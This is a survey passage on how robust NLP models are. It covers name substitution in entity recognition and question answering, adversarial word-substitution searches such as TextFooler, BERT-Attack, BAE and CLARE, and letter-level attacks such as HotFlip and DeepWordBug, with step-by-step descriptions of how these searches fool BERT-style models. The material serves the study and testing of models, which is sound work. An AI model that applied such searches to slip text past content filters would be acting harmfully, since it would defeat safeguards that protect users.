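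A name's difficulty can depend heavily on the system. Spark NLP lost ten points on *Dodo*, while Stanza lost 0.3. A list of names that one model gets wrong is therefore a poor guide to how another model would perform on them.

### Twenty-seven test sets in English, German and Hindi

Srinivasan and Vajjala extended this work to six datasets in three languages. Besides CoNLL-2003 and WNUT-17, they used MultiCoNER, a collection of Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries. They made five kinds of changed test:

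- **Shuffled:** each name changes places with others of the same type in the test set.
- **Faker:** generated names replace people and locations. The English names come from the United States, Canada or India, and the German ones from Germany, Austria or Switzerland.
- **Masked:** a masked language model replaces up to three randomly chosen words outside the names.
- **Paraphrased:** the online tool Quillbot rewords whole sentences, in English only.
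- **Combined:** masking and shuffling together.

That makes 15 English, eight German and four Hindi test sets. The table gives whole-name F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. T-NER is a library of models based on pretrained language models, and mBERT is a multilingual version of BERT that Srinivasan and Vajjala trained further for the task.

| Dataset and model | Original | Shuffled | Faker | Masked | Paraphrased | Combined |
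|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 English, T-NER | 91 | 87 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 82 |
| CoNLL-2003 English, Stanza | 92 | 89 | 85 | 85 | 72 | 85 |
| CoNLL-2003 English, Flair | 92 | 89 | 86 | 85 | 78 | 83 |
| MultiCoNER English, T-NER | 81 | 76 | 79 | 75 | 64 | 77 |
| WNUT-17, T-NER | 60 | 63 | 64 | 58 | 65 | 53 |
| CoNLL-2003 German, mBERT | 83 | 80 | 81 | 78 | – | 75 |
| CoNLL-2003 German, Stanza | 85 | 82 | 85 | 81 | – | 80 |
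| CoNLL-2003 German, Flair | 83 | 78 | 81 | 81 | – | 76 |
| MultiCoNER German, mBERT | 70 | 58 | 55 | 53 | – | 50 |
| MultiCoNER Hindi, mBERT | 62 | 55 | 61 | 52 | – | 48 |

The shuffled sets help to interpret the others because they contain no new names. Shuffling doesn't change the share of test names that also occur in the training data, yet the three English models still lose 3 or 4 points on CoNLL-2003, so unfamiliar names can't explain the loss. It must come from names in unfamiliar or implausible surroundings, or from labels that no longer fit. In one example, *Major* replaces *Nicol* at the start of a sentence about a comeback from illness, and Stanza no longer marks a name there. The same models lose 6 or 7 points with Faker's names, and part of that loss may have the same cause.

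The drop also varies between datasets in the same language. Faker's German names lowered mBERT's score by 2 points on CoNLL-2003 and 15 on MultiCoNER. Srinivasan and Vajjala suspect that the drop is larger on MultiCoNER because the model for that dataset is weaker. The text may also matter, since a short search query contains little context besides the name.

On WNUT-17, three of the five changes raised the score. Substitution usually makes a test harder by adding names that are absent from the training data, but WNUT-17's test names were already absent. Faker probably replaced some unusual names with ordinary American, Canadian or Indian ones. That would explain a 4-point gain, but not the 3-point gain from shuffling, which keeps the same names.

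The 5-point gain from paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Srinivasan and Vajjala paraphrased about 500 sentences from each English dataset and discarded those in which they could no longer match the names automatically. That left 378 sentences for WNUT-17, while the original score of 60 is for the whole test set. The remaining sentences may have already been easier, or the paraphraser may have corrected their spelling. The same problem affects the large drops from paraphrasing on the other two English datasets, which were measured on 399 and 373 sentences.

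Small differences elsewhere in the table deserve little weight. On the English MultiCoNER data, the combined set scored 77, higher than the shuffled set (76) or the masked set (75). A second disturbance is unlikely to help a model, so differences of one or two points may be due only to chance.

Srinivasan and Vajjala also checked what kind of mistake the combined changes caused for one model, T-NER on English CoNLL-2003. F1 fell by 9 points when both span and type had to be right, but by 3 points when the span alone counted. The model still found most of the names but gave more of them the wrong type.

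### Renaming the answer to a question

In extractive reading comprehension, a model is given a question and a passage and has to mark the words in the passage that answer the question. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tested whether models still find the answer when it is a name and that name is replaced. They selected questions whose answer was the name of a person, organisation, country, state or city, and replaced that name throughout the passage and question.

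They drew the new names from three sources. The first was the answers to other questions in the same test. The second was a collection of real names, with American first names and surnames from official statistics, places from a geographical database, and proper nouns for organisations. The third, an extreme case, was random strings of letters as long as the original word. They made five random versions of each test and averaged the results to get an average-case score.

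The score is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the text the model marks exactly matches an accepted answer. BERT's results were as follows.

| Dataset | Original | Other answers | Real names from databases | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
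| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

The original scores in the table cover only the questions that the program could change. These make up about 25% of the SQuAD test and 56% of the TriviaQA test. If performance on the other questions stayed the same, database names would lower the score on the whole test by about 0.6 points for SQuAD and 13 points for TriviaQA.

Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to how their builders labelled them. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, crowdworkers marked the answer in the passage. The builders of SearchQA and TriviaQA used distant supervision, meaning they collected web text for each question and treated a passage as supporting the answer if it contained the answer's words. Such a passage might name the novelist Jack Higgins without giving the fact the question is about.

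A model trained on many such examples can't learn to find the evidence, because often there is none. It can still reduce its training error by learning that Jack Higgins is a British author, or by choosing his name whenever a question calls for an author. Neither strategy works once the name changes. The results with replacement names taken from answers in the same test support this explanation. Those names are no less typical of the dataset than the originals, yet BERT's score on TriviaQA still fell by 14.4 points. It fell by another 8.6 with less familiar names from a database.

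But the test questions have the same weakness as the training questions. If a passage never states who wrote the book, a reader who knows Jack Higgins's books can answer the original question, but nobody can answer it after another name replaces his. The program still has an answer recorded as correct, but the text no longer determines it, so part of BERT's loss on TriviaQA may be unavoidable. SpanBERT, a variant trained to fill in runs of several hidden words, still scored 63.1 on TriviaQA with database names, so the passages contain the evidence for most of the questions. The experiment doesn't show how much of BERT's 23-point loss comes from missing evidence and how much from reliance on names. The two groups of datasets also differ in the text of their passages, so labelling may not be the only reason for the gap.

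Replacing place names again lowered scores more than replacing people's names. On TriviaQA, BERT lost 36.3 points when the answer was a country, state or city, 19.0 when it was a person and 16.8 when it was an organisation. Yan and colleagues point out that the training data contains only 12,000 place names, compared with 54,000 names of people and 40,000 of organisations. The large version of BERT fell from 76.3 to 52.6 on TriviaQA, almost the same loss as the smaller version.

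Yan and colleagues also compared people's names by origin. With American names, BERT scored 54.6 on both SearchQA and TriviaQA. With romanised Chinese names, it scored 46.2 on SearchQA and 44.8 on TriviaQA. The gap was smaller for SpanBERT, which fell from 63.0 to 59.3 on SearchQA and from 69.1 to 65.2 on TriviaQA. They found no link between the popularity of an American first name and the score.

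Substituting African names caused a smaller overall drop on a different version of SQuAD. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) built AfriSQuAD2 from SQuAD 2.0, which also contains questions that the passage does not answer. They collected African names of six types from Wikidata and replaced the names in the passages, questions, answers and article titles with ones drawn at random. Exact match fell from 88.1 to 84.1 for DeBERTa-large, from 85.1 to 81.6 for RoBERTa-large and from 80.8 to 79.3 for BERT-large.

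BERT looks the least affected of the three models by overall score, but its small drop combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Its exact match fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on questions with an answer and rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on questions without one, where the correct response is to give no answer. A model that declines to answer more often would produce this pattern.

### How selection, name pool and metric affect the drop

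Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, provide the clearest measure of how much the choice of names alone can change a model's score. They drew 50 random replacement names for each test item, ran a BERT-based model on every version, and reported one score for the worst version of each item and another for the best. They did this for paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same), grammar correction (repairing a faulty sentence) and coreference resolution (finding all the expressions that refer to the same person).

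| Task and names replaced | Original | Worst of 50 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, companies | 84.8 | 79.9 | 90.0 |
| Grammar correction, people | 50.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 |
| Grammar correction, countries | 47.9 | 32.1 | 51.5 |
| Coreference resolution, people | 76.5 | 60.9 | 87.9 |

With the same model, documents and list of names, the worst and best scores for coreference are 27 points apart. Someone who saw only the worst score would conclude that new names lower the model's score by 15.6 points, even though the best score is 11.4 points above the one with the original names. Names drawn at random would give a score somewhere in between, but Balasubramanian and colleagues do not report the average. They do report that only 13% of the coreference documents kept the same prediction through all 50 names, so the model is unstable even if its average score barely changes.

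In three other experiments, none of which filtered names by their effect on a model, the choice of list changed scores by about ten points. BERT's F1 on people in CoNLL-2003 is 9.3 points lower with Vietnamese names than with common American ones. Stanza's F1 on people in OntoNotes is 9.4 points lower with Thai women's names than with Indian women's names. BERT's exact match on TriviaQA is 9.8 points lower with Chinese names than with American ones. These figures are close only by coincidence, since they count words, whole names and questions respectively. But each shows that a description of a test with "random names" is incomplete unless it says which list the names came from.

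Both Lin and colleagues and Vajjala and Balasubramaniam tested Stanza on OntoNotes, which allows a rough comparison with a model-selected test. Stanza lost 31.8 points on OntoRock when only the names changed. With Faker's unfiltered names, its overall F1 fell by 3.1 points in the worst test on people and 7.8 points in the test on places. If these losses are additive, changing both people and places would lower its F1 by about 11 points.

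The filter on names cannot account for all of the remaining 21 points. OntoRock also replaces nine other types of name, often with longer ones. It leaves out dates and quantities, which stayed unchanged in Vajjala and Balasubramaniam's tests and kept the overall score higher there. On the other hand, OntoRock replaces a city with a city, and the Irish test did not. At least for places, a large drop can occur without a filter, since Stanza lost 26.8 points on them with an ordinary Irish list. For people, it lost between 2.9 and 12.5 points with unfiltered real names.

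Other differences between these studies' results come only from what each study measured. RoBERTa-CRF's 29-point loss on OntoRock is measured in F1 over whole names of 11 types. BERT's 8-point loss with Vietnamese names is in F1 over the individual words in people's names, and its 23-point loss on TriviaQA is in the percentage of questions answered exactly. Ranking these losses therefore wouldn't show which model or task is more fragile. Comparisons within one study, such as SQuAD against TriviaQA or Vietnam against the United States, are much safer.

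### Large language models since 2025

All the models above predate current large language models. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested 12 newer models on the related task of finding people's names in text so that a program can remove them for privacy. They searched public lists for real names one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. *Albanir*, for example, resembles *Albania*. They put about 12,000 such names into short passages and compared the results with those for 200 popular American first names.

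GPT-5 found 97.4% of the popular names and 72% of the ambiguous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99.3% and 81%, and GPT-5-mini found 99.6% and 86%. Flair, one of the older systems in the OntoRock comparison, found 96.5% and 83%, so the general-purpose models had no clear advantage on the ambiguous names.

Pham and colleagues deliberately chose confusing names, but did not select them by running models on them. They also wrote passages that would suit either a person or something else, so the context often doesn't show which one the name refers to. Human volunteers classified only 66% of a sample of ambiguous names as people, compared with 97% for popular names. The ambiguous sample favoured names that the models often got wrong, so the 66% can't be compared directly with the models' scores. The results show that recent models can miss real but unusual names, but not how often such names would cause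 errors in ordinary text.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark of mock politeness, includes a test that is closer to ordinary substitution. The researchers replaced the characters' names in 508 multiple-choice questions, using two fixed sets of pseudonyms, and kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships the same. They finalized the questions before running any model on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B and a base model lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average over the two sets, while a fifth model, CPR, kept its overall accuracy. Names therefore still affected the scores of several 2026 models, but two sets of pseudonyms are too few to estimate how much the loss varies with the choice of names.

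The source of the names also matters in *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), a study of language models that repair damaged entries in tables. When names made of arbitrary syllables replaced the real ones in a table of hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 for repairing the identifying columns fell from 0.88 to 0.16. This model and two others scored 0.33 to 0.37 higher with names made from ordinary words than with arbitrary syllables. Scores were higher still with real hospital records that were new to the benchmark. As with the renamed TriviaQA questions, some of the loss is unavoidable, because a model can't recall the correct identifier for an invented hospital as it may for a real one.

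## Replacing context words by sampling and by search

A program can choose new words for the text around a name in two ways. It can draw them at random from a list of plausible candidates without running the model under test, as Srinivasan and Vajjala's program did for their masked test sets. Or it can try one candidate after another on that model until the model makes a mistake. Researchers call this kind of search an adversarial attack, and the model under test the target. Lin and colleagues combined the two methods when they selected OntoRock's rewordings.

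A search tries replacement words until the model makes a mistake or the candidates run out, so the same model can look far worse under a search than on a random test. The experiments below all used models from before 2025, mostly versions of BERT.

### How a search works

Researchers developed most of these programs for text classification, in which a model gives a whole text one label, such as "positive" for a film review. TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues' *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is a typical example. It needs the target's score for each label but no access to its internal workings. Starting with a text that the target labels correctly, it goes through five steps:

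1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how much the score for the correct label falls. It ignores very common words such as *the* and *when*.
2. **Collect candidates.** For the highest-ranked word, it looks up as many as 50 words with similar meanings.
3. **Filter them.** It discards candidates with a different part of speech. It also discards any that change the sentence too much, according to a network that turns sentences into vectors and compares them.
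4. **Query the target.** It runs the target on the sentence with each remaining candidate in place.
5. **Stop or continue.** If any candidate changes the label, the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word.

The importance of a word *w* in step 1 is

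importance(*w*) = score of the correct label with *w* − score of the correct label without *w*

If deleting *w* changes the target's answer, the program adds the rise in the new answer's score to the fall in the correct answer's score. With two labels, if the correct label's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the other's rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so the importance of *w* is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Words whose deletion changes the answer go near the top of the list.

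In one published example, TextFooler altered a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced *contrived* with *engineered*, *situations* with *circumstances* and *totally* with *fully*, which changed the target recurrent network's classification from negative to positive.

Jin, Jin and colleagues do not print the intermediate scores, but invented ones can show how the search proceeds. Suppose the target model gives "negative" a score of 0.90. Deleting *contrived* lowers this to 0.60, deleting *totally* to 0.72 and deleting *situations* to 0.78, so the program starts by replacing *contrived*. The candidate that lowers the score most is *engineered*, which brings it to 0.74. The label is still "negative", so the program keeps *engineered* and moves on. Replacing *totally* with *fully* lowers the score to 0.61,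 and replacing *situations* with *circumstances* lowers it to 0.46. The label changes to "positive" and the search ends. In the real search, too, the first two replacements cannot have changed the label, because the program stops as soon as it changes.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on review sentences like this one, which average 20 words. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per sentence, and queried BERT 166 times per sentence on average. As with a worst-case score, a search that makes more attempts is more likely to find a failure.

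### What the ranking contributes

Jin, Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler choosing the words to change at random, while keeping the share of changed words the same. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on the review sentences, on news items sorted by topic (AG News), and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Original | Ranked words changed | Random words changed |
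|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

The ranking made less difference in a similar experiment in *BERT-ATTACK*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020). On MNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind as SNLI, their program reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it changed the most important words first, 20.2% when it chose words at random, and 27.2% when it changed the least important first. But it made up for a poorer choice of words by changing more of them. It changed 8.8% of the text with the ranking, 12.2% with random words and 15.0% with the least important first.

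In both experiments, the program picked the positions at random but searched for the most damaging candidate at each one, so neither tests pure sampling. Replacing words at random positions with randomly drawn words would presumably have lowered accuracy less than the last column of the table suggests.

### Where the candidates come from

TextFooler finds its candidates with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. A word therefore has the same candidates in every sentence, even if it has several senses. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", for example, TextFooler replaced *shows* with *testify*. Later programs avoid some of these mistakes by using a masked language model, whose suggestions depend on the rest of the sentence.

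| Program | Source of candidates | Changes it can make |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in a fixed set of word vectors | Replace a word |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions with the original word visible | Replace a word |
| BAE | BERT's predictions for a blank | Replace or insert a word |
| CLARE | Predictions for a blank from a small version of RoBERTa | Replace or insert a word, or merge two |

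BERT-Attack, a program by Li, Ma and colleagues, leaves the original word in place when it uses BERT to generate substitutes. They point out that if *cat* is hidden in "I like the cat", a model might just as well suggest *dog*. Leaving the word visible favours substitutes close to it in meaning, and a single run of BERT supplies candidates for every position. The program uses the first candidate that changes the target model's prediction, whereas TextFooler compares all the successful candidates.

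In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) instead hide the word and have BERT fill the blank, and they can also add a blank beside the word for BERT to fill. On film-review sentences, replacement alone lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, insertion alone lowered it to 32.1%, and replacing a word and then inserting another next to it lowered it to 19.2%.

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), adds a third operation, which replaces two words with one blank. In a news item about the government's "cybersecurity chief", CLARE could replace *cybersecurity* with *security*, insert *intelligence* before *chief*, or merge both words into *administrator*. TextFooler could not replace *cybersecurity* because its word vectors did not include the word.

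CLARE also ranks positions differently. It first finds the most damaging edit at every position, then applies these edits in order of how much each lowers the correct label's score. The ranking therefore reflects the effect of the new word as well as the loss of the old one. On AG News, CLARE changed BERT's answer for 79.1% of texts while altering 6.1% of the words, whereas BERT-Attack changed it for 63.4% while altering 7.9%. When Li, Zhang and colleagues restricted CLARE to replacing words, its success rate fell to 66.7%, so most of its advantage came from the other two operations.

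The filters affect these results as much as the source of candidates does. CLARE accepts a word only if the masked language model assigns it a high enough probability. Removing this condition raised CLARE's success rate on AG News from 79.1% to 95.7% but made the text much less natural. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to a language model, rose from 86 to 163, compared with 63 for the original texts.

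The same program can produce very different results when different researchers run it. Jin, Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 11.5%. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran it on the same dataset and got 30.7%, starting from nearly the same accuracy. They do not explain the difference, but stricter filters in their run are one plausible cause. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) lists a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for TextFooler, while Jin, Jin and colleagues give 0.7.

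### Fluent words that change the correct answer

Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the main weakness of masked language models with the sentence "the food was good". If the program hides *good*, BERT may predict *bad*, because both words often follow "the food was" in ordinary text. BERT ranks words only by how well they fit the blank, and its input includes neither the hidden word nor the review's label.

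A part-of-speech filter does not catch antonyms, since *good* and *bad* are both adjectives. A sentence-similarity filter may also miss them, because the original and altered sentences share all their other words and have the same topic. Li, Ma and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers. They concede that BERT's suggestions can still be antonyms or unrelated words, even though their method gives BERT the original word.

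Searching makes the problem worse because it tends to select the candidates for which the recorded answer is no longer correct. Suppose 2 of 50 candidates reverse the meaning of a sentence. A random draw would pick one of them 4% of the time. A search would try all 50, and a flawless sentiment model would give a different answer for exactly those two, so the program would record a successful attack on a model that had made no mistake.

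Replacing a word with one from a synonym list can also change the correct answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues describe a pair of sentences in which "a kid is running" follows from a description of a running kid. If *girl* replaces *kid* in the conclusion, it no longer follows, since the kid could be a boy. A target model that correctly changes its answer is then counted as wrong.

### Adapting the search to names

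In NER, every word has its own label and a sentence can contain several names. A program that changes only the context must therefore leave the names unchanged and avoid adding new ones. The researcher must also decide how many names the target model has to mislabel before the attack counts as successful.

The words that can invalidate an answer also differ. *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, by Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, starts from a sentence in which Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United. It classifies changing *against* to *for* as improper because this alters the meaning. But Ronaldo is still a person and Manchester United still an organisation, so the NER labels remain correct.

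Other changes seem smaller but do more harm. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) discusses a sentence in which *rackets* identifies *Wilson* as the sports company. Replacing *rackets* with *guidance* makes Wilson a person. An antonym dictionary would not catch this, because *guidance* is not the opposite of *rackets*. A useful filter for NER would protect the words that identify a name's type, but a search for mistakes ranks those same words highest.

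### Results for named entity recognition

*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) adapted several existing attack programs to NER and ran them against a BERT model trained on CoNLL-2003. The attacks used 256 test samples on which the model had originally made few or no mistakes. For each sample, a program could query the model up to 512 times within two minutes. Two of the programs, BERT-Attack and CLARE, could not change names or introduce a replacement that was itself a name. An attack succeeded if the model got at least one name wrong. In one example, changing *standings* to *ranking* made the model miss *Super G*, a skiing event.

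BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of the samples and CLARE on 37%, and each reduced F1 from 98 to 79. In the successful cases, BERT-Attack modified 22% of the words on average. CLARE modified 70%, counting insertions, so its sentences were hardly small variations on the originals.

The equal F1 values result from different kinds of mistakes. Simoncini and Spanakis label one results column "accuracy", but its values are consistent with the reported F1 only if they are precision. If so, BERT-Attack reduced precision from 98% to 72% and recall from 99% to 88%. The model then marked about 122 names for every 100 real ones, so many of its errors were extra marks. The attack did not count these as successes. They may be real mistakes, or some replacement words may have been names that the filter missed.

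Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, attacked each name separately. They adapted TextFooler to rank context words by their effect on one name's labels, and left every name in the sentence unchanged. The synonyms came from the same word vectors but needed a similarity of at least 0.5, a threshold that allows *obtained* for *bought* but excludes *forfeited*.

They tested general and biomedical datasets, using about 500 sentences from each. They counted a full success when the model mislabelled every word of a name that it had originally labelled correctly, and a partial success when it mislabelled at least half but not all of the name. The table gives their results for BERT.

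| Dataset | Names in the sample | Completely wrong | Partly wrong | Context words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 1,343 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% |
| WNUT-17 | 787 | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% |
| NCBI (diseases) | 897 | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 1,221 | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |

Across all the models and datasets, the rate of completely wrong names ranged from 20.2% to 45.0%. The highest rate was for SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific text, on BC5CDR.

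The partial rates are harder to interpret. In the published example, *purchased* replaces *bought* in "The Republic of China bought flowers", and the model then marks only *China* as the name. A model cannot get a one-word name partly wrong, and both general datasets contain many one-word names, so partial rates above 50% are surprisingly high. Dirkson and colleagues do not give separate figures for longer names. The full success rate is safer to use.

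On the two general datasets, a single replacement was enough in more than three quarters of the successful attacks, including partially successful ones. This fits the shares of changed words if many sentences were short, since one word in seven is 14%. The decisive word was usually one or two places from the name and was often a verb. Replacing a common word with a rare one, such as *healthy* with *salubrious*, was also effective, so some of these errors may come from unfamiliar vocabulary rather than from a small change in context.

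The ranking mattered here too. In a separate comparison on CoNLL-2003, full success fell from 37.3% to 9.5% and partial success from 52.8% to 20.1% when the ranking was removed.

Chen and colleagues used a method between sampling and search. They replaced a fixed number of context words per sentence, each with a random synonym or a suggestion from RoBERTa, and did not try different replacements on the target model to see which caused an error. They compared several ways to choose which words to replace, including grammatical closeness to the name, estimated importance and random choice.

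Changing five words lowered a BERT model's F1 by roughly 10 to 20 points across CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes and WNUT-17. Replacing words with RoBERTa's suggestions lowered F1 more than replacing them with synonyms, but preserved slightly less of the meaning. Both methods lowered F1 less on WNUT-17, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its short, noisy texts, where a model can't rely much on context.

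Picking the words at random was among the most effective methods, which is surprising because ranking them gave large gains in the other experiments. Random choice also changed the sentences' meaning more, so part of the drop in performance may come from damage to the text rather than a weakness in the model. Ranking may also help more when a program searches for the worst replacement, as TextFooler does, than when it accepts whatever replacement it gets.

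Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues provide the closest comparison with a more random test. They chose the words that most influenced the target model's output and replaced each with one of the five most likely words from GPT-2, an early generative language model. When they changed only the context in OntoNotes, the F1 of a BERT-CRF model fell 10.7 points, from 90.3 to 79.6. The same kind of model lost only 4.8 points on OntoRock's context changes, even though RockNER's replacements were probably less ordinary than GPT-2's. The comparison isn't exact, because Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues may have changed more words per sentence.

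### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It measures how often a particular program, with its filters and limits, can find a change that makes the target fail. A drop in F1 on a fixed test set measures how many more mistakes the target makes on one collection of changes. A high success rate is a concern when opponents are likely to look for weaknesses, as when people try to get past a content filter. It predicts errors on ordinary text poorly, because people don't usually write by trying many synonyms and keeping the one most likely to make a model fail.

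The difference is clearest in a second experiment by Dirkson and colleagues, who searched for new names instead of new context words. For each name, their program tried up to 50 others of the same type from the dataset to find one that the model mislabelled. It found one for 97.5% of the names in CoNLL-2003. Yet BERT lost only about 6 points of F1 when Agarwal and colleagues put randomly drawn Vietnamese names into the same test set.

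Both results can be true. If each replacement had an independent 7% chance of causing an error, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. The true average could be higher or lower, because some names and sentences are much harder than others. Dirkson and colleagues report only the share of names for which some candidate succeeded. They could also have reported the average error rate, since their program had to run the model on the candidates.

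The results also differ in what they count. SeqAttack's 44% is the share of text samples in which BERT-Attack made the model get at least one name wrong. In those samples, the model got an average of 20% of the names wrong, which is about 9% of names overall and close to the 11-point fall in recall. CLARE worked on fewer samples, but the model got 56% of the names wrong where it succeeded, or about 21% overall, so CLARE caused more errors in total than BERT-Attack.

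Success rates can also rise with little effect on F1. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues let their program change at most one, two or three words per sentence in CoNLL-2003, including names. As the limit increased, the success rate rose from 36% to 45% to 54%, while F1 fell from 82 to 81 to 79.

Time limits also affect the success rate. In a later experiment, Simoncini and Spanakis gave BERT-Attack one minute per sample instead of two, and its success rate was 20% rather than 44%, even though the target model was trained on only a third of the data and one would expect it to be easier to fool. The shorter limit is the most likely reason, though they do not discuss it. When they added 1,000 attacked sentences to that model's training data, the success rate fell to 12% while F1 on the ordinary test rose only from 90 to 91, so a model can become harder to attack without much change in its benchmark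 score.

Researchers can save the sentences that a search finds and use them as a fixed test for other models, but those sentences were chosen because they fooled one particular model. Jin, Jin and colleagues did this with long film reviews that TextFooler had altered until BERT misclassified them. BERT therefore got every review wrong by construction, but a recurrent network classified 85.1% of them correctly, close to its 89.8% on the original test, so the altered reviews mostly exposed mistakes peculiar to BERT.

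On SNLI, the altered sentences were harder for other models too. Two older networks classified 58.2% and 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 84.3% and 86.5% on the original test. The models may share a weakness on short sentences. But if some replacements changed the correct answer, as replacing *kid* with *girl* does, models that understood the new sentences would be marked wrong.

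## How fluent replacements differ from character-level changes

A character-level attack swaps, deletes, inserts or replaces letters inside a word and usually leaves a misspelling. The replacements in the previous sections were mostly real words and plausible names. Researchers often report both as tests of robustness, but a method that fixes a model's errors on one may not help with the other.

### What a changed letter does to a word

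BERT and most later language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, but a misspelling of it usually does not, so the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) assembles it from shorter pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows this for *development*:

| Change | Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | development | development |
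| Two letters exchanged | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| One letter deleted | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| One letter inserted | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

During training, the model learned a vector for *development* from the many sentences that contain it. After the insertion, it instead receives the vectors for *dev*, *elf*, *op* and *ment*, and must infer the word from them and the context.

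Typing errors cause trouble by splitting words into pieces that seldom occur together in the training text. Splitting alone isn't harmful. BERT's tokenizer divides the correctly spelled *adversarial* into four pieces, according to *Adv-BERT* (2020), and it also splits many rare names. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates the effect of the error from the effect of splitting. The misspelling *youneg* becomes *you* and *neg*, so the researchers also gave the model the correct word *young* split into *y* and *oung*. Both inputs have two tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain any difference in how the model responds to them.

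### HotFlip and DeepWordBug

Two of the best-known letter attacks predate BERT, and neither targeted a model that reads subword pieces. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a network that reads text letter by letter. Their program uses the network's internal gradients, which estimate how much its error would grow if an input changed slightly. For each possible replacement of a letter, the estimate is

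rise in error ≈ gradient for the new letter − gradient for the old letter

One forward and backward pass through the network gives the estimates for every position, so the program does not have to try each change. It then searches for combinations of changes that work well together. In a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday, changing *mood* to *mooP* changed the network's answer from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). The attack succeeded on 98% of items. In a related run, it changed about 4% of the characters on average.

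*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, which needs only the target model's output. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by their effect on the prediction, for example by substituting an "unknown word" entry for each. It then misspells the highest-ranked words, whereas TextFooler replaces them with other words. *Artist* can become *Artsit*, *Arxist*, *Artst* or *Articst*. A network that reads whole words treats all four as the same unknown word, so the choice of misspelling hardly matters.

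With up to 30 letter edits per text, one version of DeepWordBug lowered such a network's accuracy on news items from 90.5% to 24.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 89.3%. That is surprisingly high, because the average item has 41 words and 30 edits could misspell most of them. Even so, the choice of words clearly mattered, as it did for the word-level searches.

### Misspellings in BERT

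*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) searched all permitted one-letter edits to each film review for one that made BERT misclassify it. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. The accuracy of a recurrent network that reads whole words fell less, from 79.2% to 58.6%. That network treats almost every misspelling of *beautiful* as the same unknown word, while BERT splits each one into a different series of pieces, so a search has many more chances to find an edit that makes BERT fail.

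*TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep whole words together were more vulnerable to typing and scanning errors than those that use smaller pieces. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Pruthi and colleagues, because they searched for the most harmful edit and *TokSuite* used typical errors. A whole-word vocabulary limits the edits available to a search, but it also makes an ordinary typing error a bigger change.

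In *Adv-BERT*, a typing error in the word that most influenced the answer lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 69.0%. An error in a random word lowered it to 86.1%, and one in the least influential word to 91.7%. The random-word figure is the relevant one for judging how BERT copes with careless typing.

### How the two kinds of change compare

| | Changed letters | Replaced names or context words |
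|---|---|---|
| What changes | The spelling, but not the intended word | The word or name itself |
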